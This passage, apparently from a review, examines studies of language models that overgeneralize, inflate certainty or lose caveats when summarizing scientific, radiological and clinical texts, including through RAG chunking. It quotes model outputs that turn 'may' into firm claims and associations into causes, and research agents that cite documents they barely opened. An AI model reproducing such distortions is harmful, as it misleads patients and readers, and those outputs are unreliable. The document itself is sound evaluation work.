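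The coders can also overlook the more serious part of a change. An abstract about women with a history of gestational diabetes reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The coders recorded a change of tense, but the model had also turned an association into a causal claim.

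Peters and Chin-Yee's main reply is that a summary should be faithful to the text, whatever else might be true. They add that the hedges in many of the broadened claims, such as "suggests" or "may", don't solve the problem. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters said that generalization can seem harmless "until you realize it's changed the meaning of the original research".

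Peters and Chin-Yee concede that *NEJM Journal Watch* is a demanding comparison, because experts write it for other experts, and a university press office might exaggerate far more. They also did not tell the models what kind of writer to imitate. But they point out that abstracts are also summaries written by people, and that a model asked to summarize one faithfully should be able to stay close to it.

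These replies justify measuring departures from the text, but a change of tense doesn't show how harmful a summary is. The dulaglutide sentence is misleading mainly because it omits the time limit and the placebo comparison and adds the word "safe". The past-tense version, "was effective and safe", would have been almost as bad. The percentages are better read as the share of summaries that need checking than as the share that would mislead a patient.

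### How people and models interpret generics

Whether a change of wording misleads readers depends on how they interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and 50 runs each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 interpreted 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events".

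Each participant saw six conclusions as generics, six in the past tense and six with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Different participants saw the same finding in different forms, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from that of the content. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how widely each finding applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The table shows how far four groups' ratings of the generics were above or below those of laypeople.

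| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Scientists in the two relevant fields thus interpreted generics more narrowly than laypeople did, while the models' interpretations were broader than laypeople's. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that expertise in the field matters more than an advanced degree. A psychologist may therefore write a generic with a limited meaning in mind, and a reader or a model may interpret it as covering nearly everyone.

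The results also bear on using tense as a sign of overgeneralization. Overall, participants rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generics on how widely they applied. The difference was much larger among psychologists than among laypeople, who thought past-tense findings applied almost as widely as generics. Keeping "was effective" rather than changing it to "is effective" may therefore do little to stop the general public from overgeneralizing. Specialists are more likely to notice the difference and rely on it.

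When people were asked how best to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect, 64 percent of those who chose a wording picked "this study suggests" and only 6 percent picked the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of its 50 runs, while DeepSeek chose it in 2 and usually chose "this study suggests". The two models therefore differed in their choice of wording despite their high ratings.

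The models' ratings are limited evidence, because fifty runs of one model are not equivalent to fifty different people, and rating a sentence is a different task from summarizing an article. The models may also have been responding to the findings themselves. Peters and colleagues note that DeepSeek often cited established knowledge to justify a high rating. This may sometimes have been appropriate, since other research may well support a claim about statins.

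*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes this explanation more plausible. The study had twelve models judge everyday generics such as "Lions have manes", which people accept, and "Lions are male", which people reject although it is true of more lions. Like people's judgments, the models' judgments depended on both how common a property was and how well it distinguished the category, but they depended most on whether the model judged the statement to be factually true. A model might therefore rate a generic about statins highly because it has learned that statins work, without interpreting the sentence as a claim about every patient.

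The human sample also has limits. Nearly all the "laypeople" had a bachelor's degree, the participants came from Western countries, and nobody measured how familiar they already were with the findings.

### Headache specialists and AI summaries

Another comparison with experts gave a closer result. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) asked ten specialists to each answer one clinical question in 200 to 300 words, with citations. A Claude Sonnet model, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions using a RAG system that searched PubMed, a database of medical research. The system summarized each relevant abstract and then combined the summaries.

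Each specialist assessed all four answers to five questions that someone else had written about, without knowing which answer came from a person. This produced 200 assessments, with these average scores out of 10:

| Author | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
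| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

The specialists' answers scored significantly higher than GPT-4o's on all four measures. They did not differ significantly from Sonnet's on any measure, although the difference in usefulness was close to significant (p = 0.057), and with only ten questions the study could easily have missed a real difference. Assessors ranked the specialist's answer first in 26 of 50 comparisons and correctly identified it as the human one in 32 (64 percent), compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

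All of this is compatible with the odds ratio of 4.85, because Lozano and colleagues did not check for overgeneralization. Their measure of correctness covered invented content, false citations and misinterpretation of the literature. An answer could score well on all three and still apply a result to a broader group of patients than the study supports.

In their comments, the specialists valued doses, contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment) and statements such as "it is too premature to draw any definitive conclusion". These scope restrictions, exceptions and caveats helped make a summary useful in the clinic. People did not always supply them better than the models did. One assessor correctly identified which answer a colleague had written but thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

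### Evidence from newer models

The models in both expert comparisons date from early 2025 or before. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Peters and Chin-Yee's study with models released in 2026. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on the text of the paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably find the same generalizations. He presents this as an anecdote, and a test on one article can't show much more.

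The closest evidence comes from *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), a study of seven systems that search for documents and write longer research reports with citations. The study uses "smoothing" to mean stating a conclusion more strongly or broadly than the cited documents as a whole support. One form is scope expansion, in which a result from a particular set-up is stated as a general rule. In one report, a system wrote that a family of image-recognition models needs substantially fewer parameters and is less prone to overfitting (learning its training examples too closely). In the cited papers, the models needed less computation to train only in particular comparisons, and some papers found more overfitting when data were scarce.

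To measure smoothing, the researchers had a model extract each report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A model judge then compared the conclusion with the evidence from both agents and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. On one set of 65 research questions, 27 percent of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 51 percent from Claude Opus 5.5, 60 percent from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 percent from Gemini Deep Research.

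These percentages aren't comparable to the 2025 figures, because a conclusion drawn from many papers can go wrong in ways that a summary of one abstract can't, such as ignoring a paper with conflicting findings. The judge may also be stricter than people. When a person rescored a sample of the claims, they gave a score of 3 or more to only 62 percent of those the judge had flagged.

The systems overstated findings partly because they had barely read their sources. Sonnet 5 opened only 2 percent of the documents it cited and relied on search results for the rest. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full text of those documents, the share of misleading claims fell from 61 to 51 percent, so most of the overstatement remained even when the prompt included the passages that limited the findings.

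The ranking of companies also differs from the one in 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee found that Claude models stayed closest to their sources and recommended them for summarizing science. In these reports, however, both Claude models smoothed more claims than the two GPT-5.6 models. The tasks differ too much to show that Claude models got worse or GPT models got better, but the 2025 ranking is a poor basis for choosing a model now.

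## Tentative claims rewritten as certain ones

A summary can keep a study's patient group, dose and time limit and still overstate the certainty of its findings. If a study says nelotrine "may lower the risk of stroke in adults over 65" and the summary says it "lowers the risk of stroke in adults over 65", the summary keeps the age group but drops the uncertainty. Dropping "may" is certainty inflation, and adding a "may" that isn't in the source is certainty deflation.

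Two studies from 2026 measured these changes. Belem and colleagues had models rewrite scientific and radiological sentences, then tested whether the new versions sounded more or less certain. Du and colleagues checked whether models preserved the degree of certainty of each diagnosis in clinical records. Both found that models often make tentative claims firmer, but their medical figures differ widely, mostly because they counted different things.

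### What expressed certainty is

Expressed certainty is how sure a writer sounds, which is separate from how strong the statistics are. Shao and Sourati (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, point out that anyone who calculates a p-value or a confidence interval from the same data will get the same number, but the choice between "shows" and "suggests" depends on the writer. They scored the concluding sentences of abstracts in ten disciplines and found that the usual level of certainty differed by field, year and country, so "suggests" may signal more doubt in one field than in another. Comparing a rewrite with its source largely avoids this problem, because both texts describe the same finding.

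A summary can make a true claim and still misstate how certain its source was. If later trials prove that nelotrine works, "Nelotrine lowers the risk of stroke" will be true, but it will still misreport an author who wrote "may". Models sometimes confuse how certain a speaker sounds with whether the statement is true. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* tested how ten models turn phrases such as "highly unlikely" into numbers. Seven gave numbers similar to people's, but the models' answers also varied with whether the statement was true, when they should have depended only on how sure the speaker sounded.

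When a model summarizes a source, its hedges should match the author's certainty, whatever the model knows about the subject. The method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) repeatedly samples a model's answers to a question, estimates its confidence from them, and trains it to hedge accordingly. This helps when a model answers from memory, but the hedges it learns reflect its own confidence rather than the author's.

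### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, chosen so that half the X-ray sentences sounded certain and half uncertain. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

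The measure starts from an imaginary score, *s*, that runs from 0 to 1 and captures how certain a text sounds. For each source and its rewrite, the change in certainty is:

*d* = *s*(rewrite) − *s*(source)

The rate of certainty distortion, CD, has an upward and a downward part:

CD↑ = rewrites with *d* above 0 / all rewrites

CD↓ = rewrites with *d* below 0 / all rewrites

CD = CD↑ + CD↓

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, strengthened 42.9 percent of the scientific findings and weakened 24.8 percent, so its CD was 67.7 percent. It strengthened 1.7 findings for every one it weakened.

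There is no direct way to measure *s*. When Belem and colleagues asked a model to score sentences one at a time, it often gave the same score to a finding and to a version with "strongly" added. Comparing two texts side by side was easier for a model, so they gave GPT-5.4 mini both versions without revealing which was the original and asked it which was more confident. It chose among five verdicts: either text was clearly more confident, either was slightly more confident, or there was no clear difference.

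Models can favour a text because of its position, so the judge compared every pair twice, in opposite orders. If it picked the same text both times but once said "clearly" and once "slightly", the researchers recorded "slightly". The two verdicts conflicted for 7 to 18 percent of the scientific pairs, depending on the model and task. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, then reviewed the conflicting arguments but left about a third of these cases unresolved.

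### How far to trust the judge

To test the judge, 129 people with at least an undergraduate degree each compared the texts in 20 of 240 pairs, so each pair received about eleven ratings. The raters agreed with each other only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge agreed with individual raters about as well as they agreed with each other, and it was closer than a typical rater to the group's average view. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for an average reader, but a particular reader might well disagree with it.

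An earlier experiment suggests that most of the disagreement concerns small differences. The researchers had models make small edits to scientific findings, meant to raise, lower or preserve their certainty. Three of the researchers agreed well about the strengthened and weakened versions (kappa about 0.74) but poorly about the versions meant to be equal (0.22). A preliminary version of the judge also did worst on the equal pairs. Out of 100 pairs of each kind, it chose the right direction for 99 of the weakened findings and 91 of the strengthened ones, but called only 62 of the equal pairs equal. It contradicted itself on 25 of the other equal pairs and reported a difference in certainty for 13.

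The final judge used a different prompt, so its error rate may differ. Still, if a judge reports a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that have none, a distortion rate of 12 or 13 percent could be mostly noise. Some verdicts are also doubtful. In one X-ray report, fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a model wrote that it was difficult to determine whether there was any fluid. The two versions seem to express about the same uncertainty, but the judge gave the rewrite the highest possible score for increased certainty.

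### Results for single sentences

The table shows the percentage of sentences whose certainty changed in either direction.

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
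| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

One source said that peer influence "appears to be" a significant factor in antibiotic decisions, and Claude Haiku's paraphrase said that such decisions are "heavily influenced" by colleagues. Gemini changed "may be strongest" to "is strongest" in a finding about parents' happiness after a birth. The news versions also often replaced cautious verbs. One paper said that its studies "provide evidence" for a way of regrowing tissue. Claude Haiku wrote that scientists "have discovered" it, while GPT-5.4 nano kept the original phrase.

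The instructions may explain some of the differences between tasks. The prompt for paraphrasing science required models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which pushed them to replace its hedges even when no replacement meant quite the same thing. The prompt for simplifying X-ray sentences required them to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation. Four of the five models distorted certainty less often when simplifying than when paraphrasing.

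Most of the changes were small. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs in which one text was "clearly" more confident, the rate for news rewriting fell from 44–75 percent to 4–16 percent. Four of the five models still clearly raised confidence more often than they clearly lowered it. The larger figures are therefore best read as the share of sentences in which the judge noticed any change in confidence.

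### Inflation is more common than deflation

The next table shows the two directions separately, averaged over both tasks in each field. The percentages are rounded to whole numbers, but the ratios are calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Model | Science: up | Science: down | Ratio | X-ray: up | X-ray: down | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 19 | 22 | 0.9 | 14 | 5 | 3.0 |
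| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 | 24 | 1.5 | 16 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43 | 25 | 1.7 | 16 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33 | 17 | 2.0 | 16 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 | 33 | 1.0 | 12 | 20 | 0.6 |

Claude Haiku, Gemini and Qwen3 strengthened claims between 1.5 and 2 times as often as they weakened them, both in scientific findings and in X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama strengthened and weakened scientific findings about equally often. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano had the highest ratio of strengthened to weakened claims of all the models, while Llama weakened more sentences than it strengthened.

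There is little room to weaken a heavily hedged sentence or strengthen a very firm one, so Belem and colleagues compared how often models strengthened the least certain quarter of source sentences with how often they weakened the most certain quarter. All the models except Llama strengthened 50 to 75 percent of the least certain scientific findings and weakened a smaller share of the most certain ones. With X-ray sentences, they strengthened 25 to 30 percent of the least certain and weakened fewer than 16 percent of the most certain. If the changes had been random, the shares strengthened and weakened would have been similar.

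Belem and colleagues also repeated the scoring with a smaller model trained on people's ratings of certainty. The rates fell but were still higher for science (25 to 42 percent) than for X-ray sentences (3 to 13 percent). Llama's unusual result disappeared. According to the smaller model's scores, Llama strengthened 11.8 percent of the X-ray sentences it paraphrased and weakened only 1.2 percent. Its apparent caution may therefore come from how GPT-5.4 mini scores simplified medical language.

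All these figures are for text rewritten once. Repeated paraphrasing further inflates the certainty of X-ray sentences. An instruction to preserve certainty reduces the distortion in scientific sentences but doesn't eliminate it.

### Larger models

Four of the five models are small versions that companies sell cheaply or release for others to run, so Belem and colleagues tested larger versions of three of them on news rewriting and X-ray paraphrasing.

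Claude improved with size on the news task, from 74.8 percent with Haiku 4.5 to 66.8 with Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7 with Opus 4.7. Gemini improved less, from 75.3 percent to 69.5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The full GPT-5.4 scored 46.1 percent, slightly worse than the nano version.

In news copy, however, GPT-5.4 weakened more findings than it strengthened. It strengthened 15.1 percent, so it must have weakened about 31 percent. An editor who checked its copy only for missing hedges would overlook most of its changes. Opus 4.7 strengthened more findings than it weakened. In X-ray paraphrases, GPT-5.4 did too, with strengthening accounting for 16.2 of its 19.0 percentage points.

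All three versions of Claude distorted between 27 and 29 percent of the X-ray sentences, so model size made little difference there. The experiments ran from March to May 2026, so they don't cover later models.

### Whole documents

People usually ask for summaries of longer texts, so Belem and colleagues also tested the models on 500 abstracts from five scientific fields and the "Findings" sections of 800 X-ray reports. The models paraphrased each abstract or condensed it to one sentence, and they paraphrased or simplified each X-ray section. The judge matched claims in the original and the rewrite, then compared their certainty.

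The rates were much lower, at 15 to 25 percent of claims in abstracts and 2 to 5 percent of sentences in X-ray sections. In abstracts, the models mostly strengthened claims. Claude Haiku strengthened 21.0 percent and weakened fewer than 2 percent, and even the most balanced model, GPT-5.4 nano, strengthened three claims for every one it weakened.

The X-ray rate may be low because Findings sections contain few hedges, so it doesn't show that models handle hedges better in longer texts. Half the sentences in the earlier experiment were uncertain by design, whereas a typical Findings section is mostly plain observations such as "The right lung is clear". If one sentence in an average section of about six is hedged, and a model strengthens a quarter of hedged sentences, the rate across all sentences is about 4 percent, close to what the study found. A patient whose diagnosis depends on the hedged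 sentence would still face a one-in-four chance that the model strengthens it.

The scoring of longer texts is also less well validated. For the X-ray sections, the researchers checked the judge on 160 pairs with known intended changes, but they used the same pairs to improve its prompt, and no independent raters took part. They built no comparable test for the abstracts. The method also compares only claims that appear in both texts, so a summary that omits a hedged finding counts as undistorted.

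### The comparison with human journalists

The collection of scientific findings also contains sentences from real news stories about the same findings. Belem and colleagues' judge detected a change in certainty in 23.9 percent of these sentences, compared with 44 to 75 percent of the models' news versions.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, as Belem and colleagues acknowledge. The journalists wrote their sentences as parts of whole articles, with other sources and an editor, while the models received one sentence and an instruction to imitate a newspaper. The choice of sentences may also favour the journalists, because the researchers used only findings for which people had rated the paper's sentence and the news sentence as a close match in information. Heavily exaggerated news sentences might have received lower ratings and been excluded. A fair test would give people and models the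 same sentences and instructions.

### Diagnoses in clinical records

Du and colleagues studied longer texts and counted individual diagnoses. They collected 1,200 documents, 200 from each of six types: patient assessments, accounts of hospital stays, discharge diagnoses, two sections of radiology reports, and pathology reports. From these they extracted 9,184 pairs of cues and targets. In "no evidence of pneumonia", the cue is "no evidence of" and the target is "pneumonia".

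Each cue has one of the study's five levels of certainty, from certain absence to conditions the doctor only intends to check. The researchers favoured documents with many different levels, so their sample has more varied wording than ordinary records.

Three models then worked on each document. For one task they wrote a handoff summary for the next doctor, and for the other they rewrote the text in plain language for the patient. Let *S* be all the pairs in the sources and *S*₊ the pairs whose targets also appear in the output. The main measures are:

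target retained rate = |*S*₊| / |*S*|

uncertainty retained rate = pairs in *S*₊ that keep their level / |*S*₊|

certainty assertion rate = pairs in *S*₊ that lose their cue and become definite / |*S*₊|

In the table, "smaller shifts" is the sum of two other rates, one for pairs that moved partway toward certainty and one for pairs that became less certain. All figures are rounded percentages from the basic prompts, and the last four columns refer only to targets that the model kept.

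| Model and task | Targets kept | Same level | Made definite | Smaller shifts | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient | 33 | 34 | 45 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient | 47 | 39 | 43 | 6 | 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient | 48 | 38 | 43 | 6 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, handoff | 55 | 43 | 42 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, handoff | 50 | 46 | 38 | 7 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, handoff | 53 | 44 | 38 | 8 | 10 |

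Models kept the original level of certainty for 34 to 46 percent of the diagnoses they mentioned, and by this count they turned about two in five into definite statements. They rarely made a diagnosis sound less certain (no more than 2.2 percent). Telling them not to make hedged statements definite raised the share that kept the original level, but never above 63 percent.

The low number of targets kept is harder to interpret. A summary has to omit some diagnoses, and a version for patients may replace a medical term with an everyday one. The software searched for the same words, close variants, or phrases with the same code in a medical dictionary, so it may have counted some diagnoses as missing when they were stated in plain language.

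### Problems with the clinical count

Du and colleagues extracted the pairs with rules because they didn't want language models to label the data for a test of language models. Software searched for listed cues, then for the medical term before or after each one. Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs and found that the software had identified both the cue and the term correctly in 82 percent. If that rate holds for all 9,184 pairs, about 1,650 contain an error. A model could rewrite a document faithfully and still lose marks because the software had attached a hedge to the wrong condition.

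The paper also assigns some expressions to levels inconsistently. Its main table lists "suspicious for" under probable diagnoses, but its complete list of cues puts it under possible ones. The complete list also includes "possible" at two levels.

A larger problem is that the four reported rates total only 84 to 92 percent. They should total 100 percent, because each diagnosis that appears in the output should either keep its level of certainty, become definite, or become somewhat more or less certain. Du and colleagues don't explain the gap. It is largest in the versions for patients, where the wording changes most, so it may consist of phrases that the software couldn't classify.

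The treatment of negated findings matters even more. They account for 3,233 of the pairs, or 35 percent, and the certainty assertion rate makes little sense for them. Both "possible pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" become "pneumonia" when they lose their cue, but the first change inflates certainty while the second reverses the finding. Du and colleagues don't explain how they assigned a level to the wording in the output or how they counted negated findings that lost their cue.

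If the software searched the output for the cues on the paper's complete list, it would have misread some faithful sentences. The list for certain absence includes "no", "denies" and "absence of" but omits "not", so "You do not have pneumonia" would contain the target without a recognized cue, and the software might count it as a definite diagnosis. It could also misread "You may have pneumonia", because the list contains "may be" and "may represent" but not "may have". Both sentences are natural ways to address a patient. The shorter list in the paper's main table does include "may" by itself, so the size of this problem depends on which list the software used.

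A rough calculation shows that the share of hedged diagnoses a model made definite depends heavily on how the study scored negated ones. Suppose that 42 percent of the diagnoses the model kept became definite by the study's count, and that 35 percent of those it kept were negated and the other 65 percent were hedged. If the study counted every negated diagnosis as "made definite", only 7 of the 42 percentage points would come from hedged diagnoses, and the model would have inflated about 11 percent of them. If the study counted no negated diagnoses that way, all 42 points would come from hedged ones, and the rate would be about 65 percent. The published figures can't narrow this range because the study doesn't report results separately for each level.

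Models probably did not reverse negated findings on a large scale. When asked to classify 500 of the pairs directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on findings that were certainly absent. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 94.6 out of 100 for these findings and 67.0 for possible diagnoses.

Even a longer list of cues would miss some hedges. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used a model to extract the words that expressed doubt in chest X-ray reports. The most common was "or", as when a radiologist offers two explanations for a shadow. Neither of Du and colleagues' lists includes "or" by itself. Context also matters, since "probably pneumonia given patient history" conveys a different degree of certainty from "probably pneumonia".

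Rabaey and colleagues had four models compare pairs of hedging phrases in real sentences, then combined the results into a ranking of 42 phrases. Six clinicians then judged 50 pairs, and their choices matched the ranking 78 percent of the time on average, with individual clinicians ranging from 66 to 86 percent. Despite this variation, pairwise comparison suits hedges better than a fixed list does.

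### Why the medical rates differ

Both 2026 studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on simplifying medical text for patients, so the choice of models can't fully explain the gap between their results. Belem and colleagues found that the model changed the certainty of 20 percent of the X-ray report sentences it simplified, but only about 3 percent of sentences when it rewrote whole Findings sections. Du and colleagues found that, of the diagnoses the model kept, it made 45 percent definite.

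The task explains part of this. A model that rewrites a single sentence has little to leave out, and Belem and colleagues told theirs to preserve all the clinical information. The clinical documents averaged 572 words, and the model had to decide which details a patient needed.

The unit of counting probably has a larger effect. Every item in the clinical study originally contained a cue that the model could lose, whereas many of the X-ray sentences were plain statements with no hedge to remove. Most models strengthened 25 to 30 percent of the least certain X-ray sentences, which are the most similar to the clinical items. That is still below the clinical figure, but much closer to it than 3 percent.

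Differences in scoring may explain the remaining gap. Belem and colleagues' judge compared the overall impression of two sentences, so a model could replace "cannot exclude" with "might be" without penalty if both sounded equally uncertain. Du and colleagues required the output to stay at the same level out of five, and their method may have missed hedges and negations in unfamiliar wording.

The X-ray results therefore give the better estimate of how often a model strengthens a hedge when it rewrites one sentence. The clinical results are more relevant to long records, but "two in five" is too uncertain to use as an estimate of how often hedged diagnoses become definite. Both studies support checking medical rewrites for strengthened claims before weakened ones, since four of the five models in one study and all three in the other strengthened claims more often than they weakened them.

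Some evidence also comes from everyday medical practice. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI-drafted notes of consultations with the versions clinicians approved. In the passages they rewrote, clinicians added hedges more often than they removed them, and the pattern varied by software supplier. This is consistent with the drafts sounding too certain. But clinicians may also have added hedges because they had learned more since the consultation or wanted to be careful in a permanent record, and the comparison can't show which edits corrected errors in the draft.

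## Claims separated from their caveats by chunking

In the studies of hedges, each model received the full text it had to rewrite. In a RAG system, a caveat can be lost before the text reaches the answering model, especially if the caveat is pages away from the claim and uses different vocabulary.

### An insurance policy in fifteen chunks

Consider an invented travel insurance policy of 30 pages, or about 12,000 tokens. Section 3, on page 6, contains a promise:

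> If you fall ill and have to cancel your holiday, we will refund up to £3,000 of the cost.

The general exclusions, on page 24, contain an exception:

> Sections 2 to 9 do not cover any medical condition for which the insured person received treatment in the twelve months before the start date.

A customer who had hospital treatment for asthma in March buys the policy in May and cancels an August holiday after another attack. The correct answer is no when this customer asks the insurer's chatbot, "Can I get a refund if I fall ill and cancel my holiday?"

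The chatbot's software has split the policy into 15 chunks of 800 tokens, with the promise in chunk 3 and the exception in chunk 12. The question shares "refund", "ill", "cancel" and "holiday" with the promise but no words with the exception. An embedding search may connect "ill" with "medical condition", but chunk 12 also contains exclusions for war, alcohol and lost passports, which make its embedding less similar to a question about illness. Chunks about medical bills abroad and how to make a claim may well rank higher than chunk 12.

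If the system gives the model only the five best chunks, it receives chunk 3 but not chunk 12. The model then answers that the policy refunds up to £3,000 when a customer cancels because of illness. That answer is faithful to everything the model received, and a customer who checked page 6 would find the same promise there.

The exception is hard to find partly because of how people write contracts. It identifies the cancellation cover only by a section number, and because it applies to eight sections, its author had no reason to mention holidays. Its negative wording can also cause trouble in an embedding search. Mentioning the asthma treatment could have helped, but a customer who hasn't read page 24 doesn't know that the treatment matters.

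### Chunk size and overlap

A search that finds the promise will also return the exception if both are in the same chunk. The chance of that depends mainly on the distance between them. Let *S* be the chunk size, *O* the overlap between neighbouring chunks, and *L* the length of the passage from the start of the claim to the end of the caveat, all in tokens. A new chunk starts every *S* − *O* tokens. If the passage is equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the cuts, and *L* is between *O* and *S*, then:

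chance that one chunk holds both = (*S* − *L*) / (*S* − *O*)

The chance is 100 percent if *L* is smaller than the overlap, and zero if *L* is larger than the chunk. The table gives the chance for three distances.

| Chunk size | Overlap | Next sentence (*L* = 100) | Same section (*L* = 600) | 18 pages away (*L* = 7,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
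| 800 | 0 | 88% | 25% | 0% |
| 800 | 400 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 2,400 | 0 | 96% | 75% | 0% |
| 2,400 | 1,200 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Overlap works well for neighbouring sentences but cannot help with the insurance exception. An overlap is always shorter than its chunk, and a chunk would have to be at least 7,200 tokens long, more than half the policy, to hold both passages.

Chunking can separate a rule from its exception even when they are in neighbouring sentences. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) quotes a real credit card agreement that sets the minimum payment at 2 percent of the balance or $15, whichever is greater, plus any overdue amount. The next sentence makes an exception for balances under $15, where the minimum is the balance itself. If a chunk ended between the two sentences, the rule in the first chunk would require someone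 who owes $12 to pay $15. A short overlap between chunks would prevent this.

Very small chunks often separate claims from their caveats. *SproutRAG* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a contract limits the provider's liability and what exceptions apply. The question explicitly mentions exceptions, which most questions don't, yet two retrieval methods missed them. One retrieved a sentence with the maximum liability but no exceptions. The other linked two related sentences but missed the later sentence that listed the exceptions. Only a four-sentence passage contained the whole answer.

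Overlap increases the number of chunks to store and search. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, calculate that an overlap equal to a fraction *r* of the chunk multiplies the number of chunks by 1 / (1 − *r*), so a 20 percent overlap produces 25 percent more chunks. They compared this overlap with none on questions about Wikipedia articles and found no measurable benefit.

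That result probably doesn't carry over to caveats. The questions had short factual answers, such as a name or a date, which usually fit in one sentence. A system that cuts only between sentences keeps such an answer whole, but it can separate a claim from its exception, because the two often take up two sentences or more.

Larger chunks keep more caveats beside their claims but are harder to match with a question, because each one covers more topics. Leung and colleagues also found that the extra material can mislead the model. In one example, the question was which system a cleaning company used to safeguard its assets and keep its accounts accurate. The documents didn't contain the answer, but a long chunk included the company's plans for managing business risks, and the model presented these plans as the system.

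### How many chunks reach the model

Passing on more chunks makes it more likely that a distant caveat is included. Suppose chunk 12 of the insurance policy, which contains the exception, ranks eleventh for the customer's question. A system that passes on five or ten chunks will miss the exception, while one that passes on 20 will include the entire policy, which has only 15 chunks.

This stops working in a larger collection. If the insurer sells 40 similar policies, each with its own promise about cancelled holidays, all 40 promises may rank above the one exclusion that matters. Limiting the search to the customer's own policy prevents this. Overlap between chunks can also keep the exclusion out of the results. With an overlap of 400 tokens, the policy becomes 29 chunks and the promise appears in two of them, which may take two of the five available places.

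Experiments have produced different results on how many chunks are best. Anthropic tried 5, 10 and 20 chunks and got the best results with 20. Bennani and Moslonka instead varied the total amount of retrieved text, using a small model with 8 billion parameters. Its answers matched the reference answers about equally well with 500 to 2,500 tokens, then became 4 to 5 percent less similar by 10,000 tokens. But the model declined to answer about 30 percent of questions with 500 tokens and only 11 percent with 10,000.

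Bennani and Moslonka note that the point of decline depends on the model, so 2,500 tokens is not a general limit. A recovered caveat raises their scores only if it appears in the reference answer. For contracts and medical documents, slightly less focused answers may be worth accepting if they omit fewer exceptions.

### Evidence from credit card agreements

In the most relevant test, Hiray and colleagues wrote 1,800 questions about fees, interest and payments under real credit card agreements. They then compared full-text answers with RAG answers on a sample of 140. The model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, wrote a short program for each calculation.

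The retrieval system was sensibly designed. It searched only the relevant agreement, split the text at section headings, and divided long sections into chunks of about 900 tokens with an overlap of 160. It combined BM25 with an embedding search and passed on the best eight chunks. Eight full-length chunks contain 7,200 tokens, or 36 to 55 percent of an agreement.

| Answer counted as correct if within | Full agreement | Retrieved chunks |
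|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 75.5% | 72.9% |
| 5 percent | 85.5% | 80.1% |

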